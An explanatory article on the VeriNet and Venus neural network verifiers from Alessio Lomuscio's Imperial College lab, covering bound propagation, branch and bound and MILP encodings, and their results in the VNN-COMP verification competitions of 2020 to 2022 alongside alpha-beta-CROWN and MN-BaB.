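# Alessio Lomuscio's group in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP

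## The verification problem and how Venus and VeriNet solve it

Alessio Lomuscio leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) at Imperial College London. Two of the lab's programs, VeriNet and Venus, check neural networks by mathematical proof. Patrick Henriksen developed VeriNet with Lomuscio. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Lomuscio built the first version of Venus with Elena Botoeva, Jan Kronqvist and Ruth Misener, and the two of them later extended it. The group entered both programs in the first VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, as SAIL (2020) announced that July.

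An image classifier can classify every picture in its test set correctly and still mislabel a copy of one of them with a few pixels slightly changed. Testing the network on more pictures does not rule this out, because even a small range of allowed changes contains far more images than anyone could try. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in the range, or to find an input that violates it.

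A property to be verified is defined by a network N, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It holds if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The usual example is local robustness, which is defined for an image that the network correctly assigns to class c and a small number ε. X contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε, and Y contains every output in which c scores higher than any other class. If the property holds, changing each pixel by at most ε cannot alter the label. An input in X whose output is not in Y is called a counterexample. The guarantee covers one image and one ε, so experiments in this field repeat the check over dozens of images.

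Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that the competition's problem files describe the counterexample, not the property. An answer of SAT (satisfiable) therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the property holds.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance of the kind it supports, where an instance is one network, one property and one time limit. Most of the networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the network is a linear function and the problem is easy, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so a complete verifier may need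 a very long time. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method to be fast on every instance. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, credit the NP-completeness result to Guy Katz and colleagues.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h1 − h2. The property to verify is that y is at most 1.2. When x is positive, h2 is zero and y = x. When x is negative, h1 is zero and y is again x. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the property holds. A verifier must prove this with a mechanical procedure that also works on networks with thousands of ReLUs.

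Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU, which has a kink at zero, by two straight lines, one that never rises above the function and one that never falls below it. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, VeriNet's lower line is u/(u − l) · z and its upper line is u/(u − l) · (z − l). The two lines have the same slope, so they are parallel. Here l = −1 and u = 1, which gives:

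- h1 lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2
- h2 lies between −x/2 and (1 − x)/2

Bound propagation passes such lines through the network layer by layer. The largest possible y combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + x/2 = x + 1/2. At x = 1 this bound is 1.5, which is more than 1.2, so the proof fails even though the property is true. It fails because the lower line for h2 allows h2 to be −1/2 at x = 1, and a ReLU cannot output a negative value.

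When the bounds cannot settle a problem, branch and bound splits it into smaller cases and bounds each one again. In this example, the input can be split at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the input of h1 is never negative and the input of h2 is never positive, so h1 = x and h2 = 0 exactly, and y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, and y is at most 0. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the proof succeeds.

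A better lower line would have made the split unnecessary. With zero as the lower bound on h2, y is at most (x + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1. According to Bak and colleagues, Christopher Brix and Thomas Noll of RWTH Aachen University built Debona, a fork of VeriNet, that allows the two lines to have different slopes for this reason. But the other natural candidate for the lower line, −x, makes the bound on y worse, raising it to 2. No fixed choice suits every network, and alpha-beta-CROWN, which later finished ahead of VeriNet, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, according to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*.

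### VeriNet: propagate, search, split

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) describes the four-step loop that VeriNet runs.

1. **Symbolic interval propagation.** This is VeriNet's form of bound propagation. For each node it stores a single linear equation in the network's inputs, plus a list of errors. Each error is the amount by which the node's value could change if one earlier ReLU were on its upper line and not its lower one. In the small network the equation for y is simply x, with an error of +1/2 from h1 and −1/2 from h2. Adding the positive errors gives the upper bound x + 1/2 from before.
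2. **Linear-programming check.** An off-the-shelf solver looks for an allowed input that is compatible both with the bounds and with a violation. For a classifier VeriNet runs this check once per wrong class. If every check comes back empty, the property holds and the run ends. Here the solver can return any x from 0.7 upwards, say x = 1.
3. **Search for a counterexample.** The solver's answer may be an artefact of loose bounds, so VeriNet runs it through the real network. At x = 1 the output is 1, which is no violation. VeriNet then starts gradient descent from that point to shrink the gap between the correct class's score and the wrong one's, clipping each step to the allowed inputs. In this case there is nothing to find.
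4. **Adaptive splitting.** VeriNet picks the ReLU whose error does most to loosen the bounds that matter, makes one case where its input is negative and one where it is positive, and goes back to the first step for each.

In the small network, only h1 has an error that raises the upper bound, so VeriNet splits h1. This proves the case x ≤ 0 immediately, but the case x ≥ 0 needs another split. A ReLU split improves the lines only in later layers, and h2 is in the same layer as h1, so it keeps its old lines. The bound becomes x + x/2, which is still 1.5 at x = 1. Splitting h2 as well completes the proof, whereas splitting the input took only one split.

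Splitting makes VeriNet complete for ReLU networks. A split ReLU is linear in each of its two cases, so its error disappears, and once all n ReLUs are split, the bounds are exact. At worst, VeriNet explores 2ⁿ cases. For curved activation functions such as Sigmoid and Tanh, VeriNet is sound but not complete. The theorem guarantees soundness only under exact arithmetic. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that VeriNet does not guard against floating-point rounding, though they knew of no robustness result that rounding had invalidated.

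VeriNet bounds each curved function with the straight lines that leave the least area between themselves and the curve. The upper line is the chord between the curve's two endpoints, if that stays above the curve. If not, it is the tangent at the midpoint of the interval, or, if that also cuts the curve, the tangent that passes through the lower endpoint. There is no formula for this last tangent, so VeriNet approximates it step by step, using only lines that stay above the curve. Stopping early therefore makes the bound a little looser but never wrong.

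The main experiment compared VeriNet with Neurify, an earlier verifier of the same type, on three fully connected networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Of 1,350 instances, the verifiers proved 810 safe and found counterexamples for 453, and both timed out on 81. Henriksen and Lomuscio excluded the remaining six because Neurify failed to stop after its one-hour limit. VeriNet found every counterexample in under a second, while Neurify ran for the full hour on several. In total, VeriNet was 4,068 times faster on these cases, though a few timeouts, each counted as 3,600 seconds, account for much of that figure. VeriNet was faster because its gradient search found nearly all the counterexamples without splitting, which it needed in only one of the 453 cases. On safe instances that needed splitting, where there was no counterexample to find, VeriNet was about ten times faster.

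VeriNet's results on larger networks depended heavily on ε. On a convolutional network with 56,384 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, VeriNet proved 43 of 50 properties at ε = 0.1 and found 5 counterexamples. At ε = 0.5 it proved none, found 13 counterexamples and left 37 undecided. As far as Henriksen and Lomuscio knew, this network was the largest that any complete method had handled by 2020.

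### DeepSplit: which ReLU to split

VeriNet's 2020 splitting rule is based only on a ReLU's own error. Henriksen and Lomuscio pointed out in *DEEPSPLIT* (2021) that this misses part of the benefit of splitting. Splitting a ReLU directly removes its error, but it also narrows the input range of ReLUs in later layers, so their lines fit more closely. This indirect effect can be larger than the direct one.

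DeepSplit gives each ReLU h the score

s(h) = direct(h) + Σ α(h, k) · s(k),

where the sum runs over the ReLUs k in later layers and α(h, k) estimates the share of k's error that a split of h would remove. The estimate is the error from h at k divided by k's upper bound (or by its lower bound, if the error is negative). The reasoning is that once k's upper bound drops to zero, k always outputs zero and has no error left. DeepSplit works backwards from the last hidden layer, whose ReLUs have no indirect effect. Suppose an early ReLU has a direct score of only 0.1, but a split would remove half the error of four later ReLUs that score 0.5 each. Its total is 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.1, and DeepSplit takes it first.

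The same paper made three other changes. DeepSplit can split inputs as well as ReLUs, down to a set depth. It gives the linear-programming solver tighter constraints for earlier splits. It also adds a second form of bound propagation, which substitutes backwards from the output and uses either 0 or z as the linear lower bound for each ReLU. VeriNet included all three changes by the 2021 competition.

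Henriksen and Lomuscio tested DeepSplit on networks from the 2020 competition, with 30 minutes per instance and the same workstation for every verifier. On the fully connected networks, it was 90 times faster than VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum, a verifier by Stanley Bak, measured on the instances that each solved most quickly. It solved only slightly more instances, with 109 proofs against nnenum's 107 and 68 counterexamples against VeriNet's 66. On the convolutional networks, the speed-ups were 12.3 and 7.4 times. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, proved more properties on these networks than DeepSplit, 251 to 240, but it was slow and found only 3 counterexamples to DeepSplit's 42. The comparison left out verifiers that rely on graphics processors.

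Their ablation test, which switched off one ingredient at a time on a two-layer network, shows more clearly what caused the gains. Without the indirect score, DeepSplit took 13.6 times as long and explored about 174,000 branches instead of 8,600. Without the second form of bound propagation, it took 176 times as long and left 3 of the 75 instances unsolved. So on this network, the tighter bounds mattered more than the splitting rule DeepSplit is named after.

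Researchers are still finding better ways to split. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which cases to explore, with speed-ups of up to 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) cuts the input range along arbitrary hyperplanes, whereas earlier methods cut along one input at a time.

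### Venus: exact encoding and dependencies

Venus encodes the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, whereas VeriNet approximates the network and then refines the approximation. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) describe the first version of Venus in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*.

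Venus first computes bounds on every ReLU's input. If the bounds fix the sign, the ReLU is stable and a single linear equation describes it. Each undecided ReLU gets a binary variable δ, which is 1 if the ReLU is active (passing its input through) and 0 if it is inactive. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · δ, h ≤ z − l · (1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h = 0. Venus adds a constraint that the property is violated and gives the whole program to a commercial solver, Gurobi. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. Gurobi does its own branch and bound, first letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1 and then fixing them to 0 or 1 one at a time.

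Venus adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of the binary variables. The small network has two binary variables and so four combinations, but h1 and h2 cannot both be positive, since x and −x cannot both be. The constraint δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, which Botoeva and colleagues call a dependency cut, removes that case. In general, each dependency between two ReLUs rules out a quarter of all combinations. The solver would not need the cut in this example, because the MILP's lower bounds h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ −x already give y ≤ 1. Venus's test would also narrowly miss this pair, because it uses strict inequalities and both inputs reach zero at the same point.

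Venus finds dependencies within a layer by setting one ReLU's input to zero and checking whether another's input must then be positive or negative. Between consecutive layers, it checks whether switching off a ReLU fixes the sign of the input to a ReLU that it feeds. Venus does these checks while the solver is running, because each ReLU that the solver fixes can reveal new dependencies. The checks take time, so Venus runs them at only a small fraction of the points where the solver allows it.

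Venus also splits the input range, halving the range of one input at a time and choosing the one where this stabilises the most ReLUs. This works well for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, but badly for MNIST images, which have 784. Venus therefore stops splitting the input range when the estimated gain no longer justifies another level of splits.

Botoeva and colleagues limited each verifier to an hour per problem and a day per benchmark. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved. Marabou is built on constraint solving, and NSVerify is the Imperial group's earlier MILP tool.

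| Verifier | ACAS Xu (172) | MNIST (100) | CIFAR-10 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurify | 167 | 65 | 76 |
| Marabou | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| NSVerify | 6 | 95 | 100 |

Venus came first or tied for first on every benchmark, although Neurify found counterexamples faster. Dependency analysis explains only part of this. The researchers switched it off for ACAS Xu, so the result there comes from splitting. On MNIST, the plain encoding solved 98 of the 100 problems in 13,555 seconds, and adding only dependency cuts reduced the time to 9,729 seconds without solving any more. A tighter encoding that Ross Anderson and colleagues had published in 2019 helped more, solving all 100 in 6,778 seconds by itself. Using everything together took 5,953 seconds.

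In Venus2, the version that competed in 2021, Kouvaros and Lomuscio then used dependencies to choose which ReLU to branch on, a choice the first Venus had left to Gurobi. Venus2 builds a graph whose points are pairs of a ReLU and a state, "active" or "inactive", with an arrow wherever one state forces another. It follows the arrows from both states of each ReLU to count how many other states that ReLU would settle, and branches on the one with the highest count. It repeats this to a set depth and then solves each remaining case as a MILP with fewer binary variables. In the small network, branching on h1 also decides h2, which leaves two linear programs and no binary variables. Building the graph takes a lot of computation, so Venus2 makes several splits from each graph. It starts branching only if Gurobi has not solved the original problem after a set amount of search.

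The experiment used all 336 instances on fully connected ReLU networks from the 2020 competition, again with 30 minutes each. Venus2 solved every one, in 97 seconds on average. The runner-up, nnenum, solved 293 and averaged 237 seconds. The gap was widest on the hardest set, a six-layer MNIST network with ε = 0.05, where Venus2 solved all 25 instances, VeriNet 8 and the first Venus 3. The dependency idea did help on this set, since Venus2 solved only 18 instances when Kouvaros and Lomuscio made it choose its ReLUs at random. Venus2 was slower on easy instances. It averaged 11.3 seconds on ACAS Xu against 1.8 for nnenum, and both nnenum and VeriNet solved more of the MNIST instances within the first 100 seconds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to the time Venus2 spends building graphs and encodings. That time matters more under the limits of two to five minutes that the 2021 competition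 set for the same families of networks.

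## The competitions of 2020 and 2021

### The unranked event of 2020

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University organised the first VNN-COMP. In the *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, Johnson (2020) announced a friendly event with no rankings, because the field was still so young. The organisers wanted researchers to share benchmarks, agree on file formats and learn which methods suit which problems. Because of the pandemic, they held the results workshop online, on 21 July 2020 (VNN20, 2020).

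Bak (2020) reports in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that 18 participants planned to enter before the pandemic. Eight tools eventually took part, including Venus and VeriNet. The five benchmarks were the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, three sets of MNIST classifiers and one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Only one tool entered all five, and the average was three.

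In 2020, each team ran its own tool on its own hardware. According to Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, the machines had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 GB of memory. A faster tool may simply have had more processors. Brix and colleagues call the results incomparable for this reason, and they report no scores or times for that year.

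SAIL reported that both its tools were "among the top-performing in several benchmarks", but gave no figures. The later experiments by Kouvaros and Lomuscio are a better comparison of the two on the 2020 networks, because every tool ran on the same workstation.

The group also supplied three of the MNIST networks, which are fully connected, with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 ReLUs each. In 2021, the VeriNet team proposed them again as a benchmark called mnistfc, with 15 new images and two values of ε, 0.03 and 0.05, which makes 90 instances.

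### Common files, rented machines and points

Stanley Bak joined Liu and Johnson as an organiser of the 2021 competition, which had twelve teams. The organisers now required two standard file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. Teams submitted scripts to install and run their tools, and the organisers ran these on rented Amazon machines that cost about three dollars an hour. A team could choose a machine with 48 processors and no graphics processor (GPU), or one with a GPU but only 8 ordinary processors.

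Each team could propose one benchmark, with time limits totalling at most six hours. Eight benchmarks counted towards the ranking. A ninth, cifar2020, reused two networks from the year before and served only to measure progress. Teams could tune their tools to each benchmark beforehand.

Bak and colleagues give the points for each instance as follows:

- 10 points for a correct proof, or for a counterexample that was hard to find
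- 1 point for a counterexample that random tests or a simple attack could also find
- −100 points for a wrong answer
- 2 extra points for the fastest tool and 1 for the second fastest

For example, on one ACAS Xu instance nnenum finished in 6.4 seconds and got 12 points, Venus took 10.5 seconds and got 11, and VeriNet took 41.1 seconds and got 10. Alpha-beta-CROWN and the University of Oxford's OVAL each took more than a minute and also got 10. The organisers treated times within 0.2 seconds as equal and counted any time under one second as one second, so several tools could get the two-point bonus on the same easy instance.

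The organisers then converted points into a benchmark score:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points).

A tool with a negative total got zero. The overall score was the sum over the eight benchmarks, so the maximum was 800. Every benchmark had the same weight, however many instances it contained. The best tool on ACAS Xu earned 1,910 points from 186 instances, while the best on oval21 earned 164 points from 30. A proof, worth ten points, therefore added about 0.5 to the overall score on ACAS Xu and about 6 on oval21.

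Start-up time also complicated the speed bonuses, because some tools need several seconds to load their software and acquire a GPU, which is longer than an easy ACAS Xu instance takes to solve. The organisers measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and subtracted it. ERAN started in 3.7 seconds without the GPU and in 7.1 seconds with it. According to the notes in the 2021 results repository of VNN-COMP, the organisers at first subtracted the shorter time from all its runs, which added a few seconds to those that used the GPU. With that method, OVAL beat ERAN by 582.0 to 581.1. With separate start-up times, ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL 581.8. The organisers gave both third place. VeriNet was second either way, with 701.2 or 705.0.

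### Majority or odd one out

Stony Brook AI Institute's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021) puts the problem of judging wrong answers first among the competition's difficulties. In 2021 a tool could answer SAT without producing a counterexample. If another tool answered UNSAT, the organisers knew that one of the two was wrong but had no direct way to tell which.

They considered two rules for conflicting answers. Under voting, the majority answer is treated as correct, and any tool that disagrees loses 100 points. Under odd-one-out, a tool loses points only if it alone contradicts all the others, and any other conflict removes the instance from scoring. If three tools answer UNSAT and two answer SAT, the two lose points under voting, but the instance is dropped under odd-one-out. If four tools answer UNSAT and one answers SAT, that one loses points under both rules.

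If four tools made the same mistake and a fifth found a real counterexample, the fifth would lose 100 points for a correct answer. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that both rules are imperfect, and they recommended that future competitions require tools to output their counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. The choice of rule changed the 2021 scores only slightly, but enough to matter in the close race for third place. The benchmark scores below use the odd-one-out rule and separate start-up times.

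### VeriNet's second place

| Place | Tool | Overall score | Scored benchmarks entered | Answers judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 779.7 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | VeriNet | 705.0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | ERAN | 643.4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | OVAL | 581.8 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Marabou | 339.0 | 7 | 26 |
| 6 | Debona | 201.9 | 4 | 14 |
| 7 | Venus | 189.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | nnenum | 184.6 | 3 | 0 |

VeriNet's lead over OVAL came partly from entering one more benchmark, a set of residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. But VeriNet also led on the seven benchmarks that both entered, by 617.0 to 581.8.

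VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN were the only tools to score above 80 on all eight benchmarks, though VeriNet did not lead any of them. In this table, "solved" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Networks | VeriNet solved | Top tool solved | VeriNet's score | VeriNet's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 185 | 185 (nnenum) | 97.0 | 2 |
| mnistfc | Fully connected, MNIST | 60 | 70 (alpha-beta-CROWN) | 92.7 | 2 |
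| oval21 | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 14 (OVAL) | 88.4 | 3 |
| cifar10_resnet | Residual, CIFAR-10 | 48 | 58 (alpha-beta-CROWN) | 88.0 | 2 |
| eran | ReLU and Sigmoid, MNIST | 49 | 61 (alpha-beta-CROWN) | 87.8 | 2 |
| marabou-cifar10 | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 52 | 53 (alpha-beta-CROWN) | 86.9 | 4 |
| verivital | With pooling layers, MNIST | 58 | 60 (alpha-beta-CROWN) | 82.4 | 4 |
| nn4sys | Database indexing | 71 | 75 (alpha-beta-CROWN) | 81.9 | 2 |

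VeriNet's lowest scores came from slowness rather than unsolved instances. On verivital, it solved 58 instances, as many as OVAL and ERAN, but earned no speed bonus. OVAL and ERAN scored 98.6 and 98.4 because they were usually among the fastest. On nn4sys, alpha-beta-CROWN beat VeriNet by 159 points, of which 146 were bonuses for being fastest on 73 instances.

By contrast, VeriNet was fastest or tied for fastest on all 49 instances it solved on eran and on 57 of the 60 it solved on mnistfc. It fell behind on these benchmarks because alpha-beta-CROWN proved 12 more properties on eran and 10 more on mnistfc.

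Brix and colleagues note that VeriNet was the only top tool that ran without a GPU. Its developers listed GPU support, so they presumably chose the 48-processor machine. Bak and colleagues observed that tools with GPUs generally did better, and VeriNet is the clear exception. It is hard to say how much a GPU would have helped it, since the organisers ran VeriNet on only one of the two machines.

### Debona, the fork of VeriNet

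Debona, whose upper and lower lines need not be parallel, entered four of the eight scored benchmarks.

| Benchmark | VeriNet solved | Debona solved | VeriNet's score | Debona's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 185 | 126 | 97.0 | 56.9 |
| eran | 49 | 49 | 87.8 | 56.0 |
| mnistfc | 60 | 59 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| nn4sys | 71 | 46 | 81.9 | 0 |

The organisers judged 14 of Debona's answers wrong. Its point totals imply that 2 of these were on eran and 12 on nn4sys, where it ended with −722 points and so scored zero. On eran, Debona solved as many instances as VeriNet and would have scored about 86 without the two penalties, which explain nearly the whole gap between the two tools. Bak and colleagues left finding the cause of the errors to a follow-up study.

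The comparison is weak evidence on whether independent lines are better than parallel ones, because Debona started from the VeriNet of the 2020 paper and lacked the DeepSplit improvements, one of which also drops the parallel lines. Debona still did nearly as well as VeriNet on mnistfc and eran, which suggests that its looser restriction on the lines helped. It did much worse on ACAS Xu, probably in large part because VeriNet could by then split inputs.

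### How Venus came seventh

Venus's overall score came from three benchmarks, with 93.1 points on ACAS Xu, 67.6 on mnistfc and 28.5 on nn4sys. On ACAS Xu it solved 184 instances, one fewer than VeriNet, and finished fifth, ahead of alpha-beta-CROWN.

The mnistfc result is more surprising, because Venus2 had solved every instance on these three networks when Kouvaros and Lomuscio gave it 30 minutes per instance. In the competition it solved 47 of 90, while VeriNet solved 60. The most likely reason is the much shorter time limits, though the images and the machine were also different.

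On nn4sys, Venus solved 35 instances but got only 250 points. Its one wrong answer must have been on this benchmark, since 35 correct answers at 10 points each, minus a 100-point penalty, make exactly 250.

The penalty did not lower Venus's rank. Without it, Venus would have had 350 points on nn4sys. The best tool had 878, so Venus's benchmark score would have risen from 28.5 to 39.9 and its overall score from 189.2 to 200.6, still below Debona's 201.9. A correct answer on that instance would have added another 10 points on nn4sys, which would have brought the overall score to only 201.7. If the organisers had dropped the penalties for every tool, Debona would have had about 286.

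Venus finished low mainly because it did not enter the other five scored benchmarks. An average score of 30 on those five would have been enough to reach Marabou's fifth-place total of 339.0 points. Three of the five included networks with Sigmoid functions, residual connections or pooling layers, and Venus was built for plain ReLU networks. The other two, oval21 and marabou-cifar10, used convolutional ReLU networks.

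Venus received a prize, which the group announced in SAIL's *Venus wins the Beat-Randgen Award at VNN-COMP'21* (2021). Randgen is a thirteenth entry in the results that found only easy counterexamples, apparently by random testing. It scored 1.9 overall, and all twelve teams beat it, so the award doesn't show how Venus compared with other verifiers.

### Two winners on mnistfc

The group's other announcement of July 2021, SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award*, also describes VeriNet as the winner of the mnistfc category. However, the final report by Bak and colleagues, dated 31 August, lists alpha-beta-CROWN first in that category with 772 points and VeriNet second with 716. The 92.7 is VeriNet's points as a percentage of alpha-beta-CROWN's.

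SAIL does not seem to have made a mistake. On 19 July, VNN-COMP (2021) issued the alpha-beta-CROWN team an award certificate, signed by the three organisers, that lists five benchmarks the tool had won: verivital, eran, cifar10_resnet, nn4sys and marabou-cifar10. In the final scores, alpha-beta-CROWN leads on those five and on mnistfc, so the ranking on mnistfc very probably changed after the workshop. Intelligent Control Lab's *2nd International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP'21)* (2021) noted that the final report was still to come at that point.

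The notes in the results repository describe two changes to the scoring after the workshop, but neither the notes nor the final report connects them with mnistfc. One of them, the correction to ERAN's start-up time, is an unlikely explanation. Undoing it lowers VeriNet's overall score from 705.0 to 701.2, whereas first place on mnistfc alone would have added 7.3 points.

The other change is more promising. The organisers deleted all the mnistfc answers of RPM, a tool from Stanford University, because of a bug in how it read the property files. Those answers could have lowered alpha-beta-CROWN's score. If alpha-beta-CROWN proved a property that no other tool could settle, and RPM wrongly answered SAT, the two answers would conflict with no majority, and the instance would not count for any tool. Without RPM's answer, alpha-beta-CROWN would get 12 points, 10 for the proof and 2 for being fastest.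 Five such instances would be worth 60 points, more than its final lead of 56.

This is only a reconstruction, since the notes do not record RPM's answers. But it is consistent with the results on mnistfc, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved 49 properties and no other tool proved more than 39. VeriNet finished second on its own benchmark in the final scores, and the category win that SAIL announced was in the provisional July results.

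## The 2022 competition and the comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN

Eleven teams entered the 2022 competition, and VeriNet finished third. Müller and colleagues give the top four overall scores as 1274.9 for alpha-beta-CROWN, 1017.5 for MN-BaB (a newcomer from ETH Zurich), 892.4 for VeriNet and 534.0 for nnenum. The maximum was 1300, because the organisers scored twelve benchmarks and counted the two halves of one separately. VeriNet now ran on a machine with a GPU and 32 ordinary processors, and both tools ahead of it also used GPUs.

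Two rule changes matter for the result. Every correct answer now earned 10 points, so an easy counterexample was worth as much as a proof. A tool that answered SAT also had to supply the counterexample, and this requirement replaced the voting rules of 2021. Without a valid counterexample, the tool lost 100 points, even if its answer was right. This happened once to alpha-beta-CROWN, which found a counterexample but did not save it to disk, and the penalty lowered its overall score by about 14 points.

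Venus did not enter, although it had improved since 2021. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested it on the 2021 oval21 benchmark, which uses convolutional networks that older versions of Venus2 could not run. The new version proved 17 of the 30 properties, while the best tools in the 2021 competition had proved 11. The code they tested dates from 18 July 2022, four days after the competition's deadline for tools (VNN-COMP, 2022), and came from a branch named "vnncomp". The group may have meant to enter and run out of time.

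### How alpha-beta-CROWN works

Huan Zhang, Kaidi Xu, Shiqi Wang and colleagues at several American universities developed alpha-beta-CROWN. Like VeriNet, it bounds the network's output and splits a ReLU when the bounds are too loose. The underlying method, CROWN, starts from the output and works backwards, substituting each layer's linear bounds until only the inputs remain.

The "alpha" part comes from *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). For a ReLU whose input z has an undecided sign, the lower bound is the line α · z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Every choice of α gives a sound bound, so the program can adjust α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound and stop at any step.

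In the small network from the first section, y = h1 − h2 and the property is that y is at most 1.2. The lower line for h2 is −αx, which gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx. This bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 + α. VeriNet's parallel lines fix α at 1/2, whereas gradient ascent lowers it to 0, which proves the property without a split. The second form of bound propagation that VeriNet gained with DeepSplit allows only α = 0 and α = 1, the two ends of the range.

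Xu and colleagues also optimise the slopes used to compute the input range of each hidden ReLU. A linear-programming solver treats these ranges as fixed, so the optimised bounds can be tighter than the solver's. VeriNet's linear-programming check has the same limitation, because bound propagation sets the ranges before the check runs.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added the "beta" part, which handles splits. Each case of a split has a condition, such as z ≥ 0. Ordinary bound propagation treats the split ReLU as linear but does not enforce the condition when finding the worst input.

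Suppose the property of the small network is instead that y is at least −1.2, and the verifier has split h1 and is working on the case x ≥ 0. Then h1 = x, and the upper line for h2 gives y ≥ x − (1 − x)/2 = 1.5x − 0.5. The minimum of this expression over the whole input range is −2, at x = −1, which is outside this case. Beta-CROWN subtracts β · x from the expression, where β ≥ 0. Because x is never negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so the result is still a sound lower bound. With β = 1.5 the bound is −0.5 for every x, which is above −1.2, so the property holds in this case. Beta-CROWN optimizes β and α together by gradient ascent.

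If z depended on only one input, a verifier could narrow the range of x. In a real network, z usually depends on many inputs, so this doesn't work.

VeriNet passes split conditions to its linear-programming solver. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the ranges are fixed, the best α and β give exactly the solver's bound, so replacing the solver loses no precision. It also makes bounding faster, because linear-programming solvers are hard to run on a GPU, while bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN can bound thousands of cases in one batch, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports tens of thousands.

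Wang and colleagues compared Beta-CROWN with BaBSR, an older verifier based on linear programming, on a CIFAR-10 network with 100 properties. On average, BaBSR explored 1,021 branches per property in 2,368 seconds, and it timed out on 36% of the properties. Beta-CROWN explored about 208,000 branches in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. The BaBSR figures come from its own developers, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

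VeriNet had GPU support in 2022, but its developers still described a method built around linear programming, and verifying large networks required a licence for Xpress, a commercial solver. The GPU therefore probably sped up only part of the computation.

The third ingredient, new in 2022, is cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without excluding any of the network's possible behaviour. Venus's dependency cuts are an example, but each links only two ReLUs, in the same or neighbouring layers. Zhang and colleagues use the commercial MILP solver CPLEX to generate more general cuts, which can link ReLUs in any layers. They run CPLEX on CPUs, with its own branching switched off, while the GPU continues splitting. Each new cut gets a multiplier that works like β. VeriNet's developers do not describe using anything comparable.

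The effect is visible on the oval21 benchmark. In 2021, VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN each proved 11 of the 30 properties. In 2022, on the same networks with a new sample of images, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 25 and VeriNet proved 17.

On the small fully connected networks of mnistfc, alpha-beta-CROWN also used a MILP encoding with Gurobi as the solver, much as Venus does. GPUs alone therefore do not explain alpha-beta-CROWN's lead over VeriNet on that benchmark.

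### MN-BaB and constraints over several neurons

MN-BaB also combines bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes its distinctive feature, constraints that each cover several neurons in a layer. Lines drawn for one ReLU at a time don't capture how the ReLUs' outputs are related. In the small network, h1 − h2 always equals x, so a constraint on both ReLUs together proves that y is at most 1 without splitting or choosing slopes.

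MN-BaB enforces these constraints with multipliers, as Beta-CROWN does for splits, and uses the multipliers to choose which ReLU to split. Ferrari and colleagues point out that DeepSplit's score, by contrast, requires two different bounding procedures.

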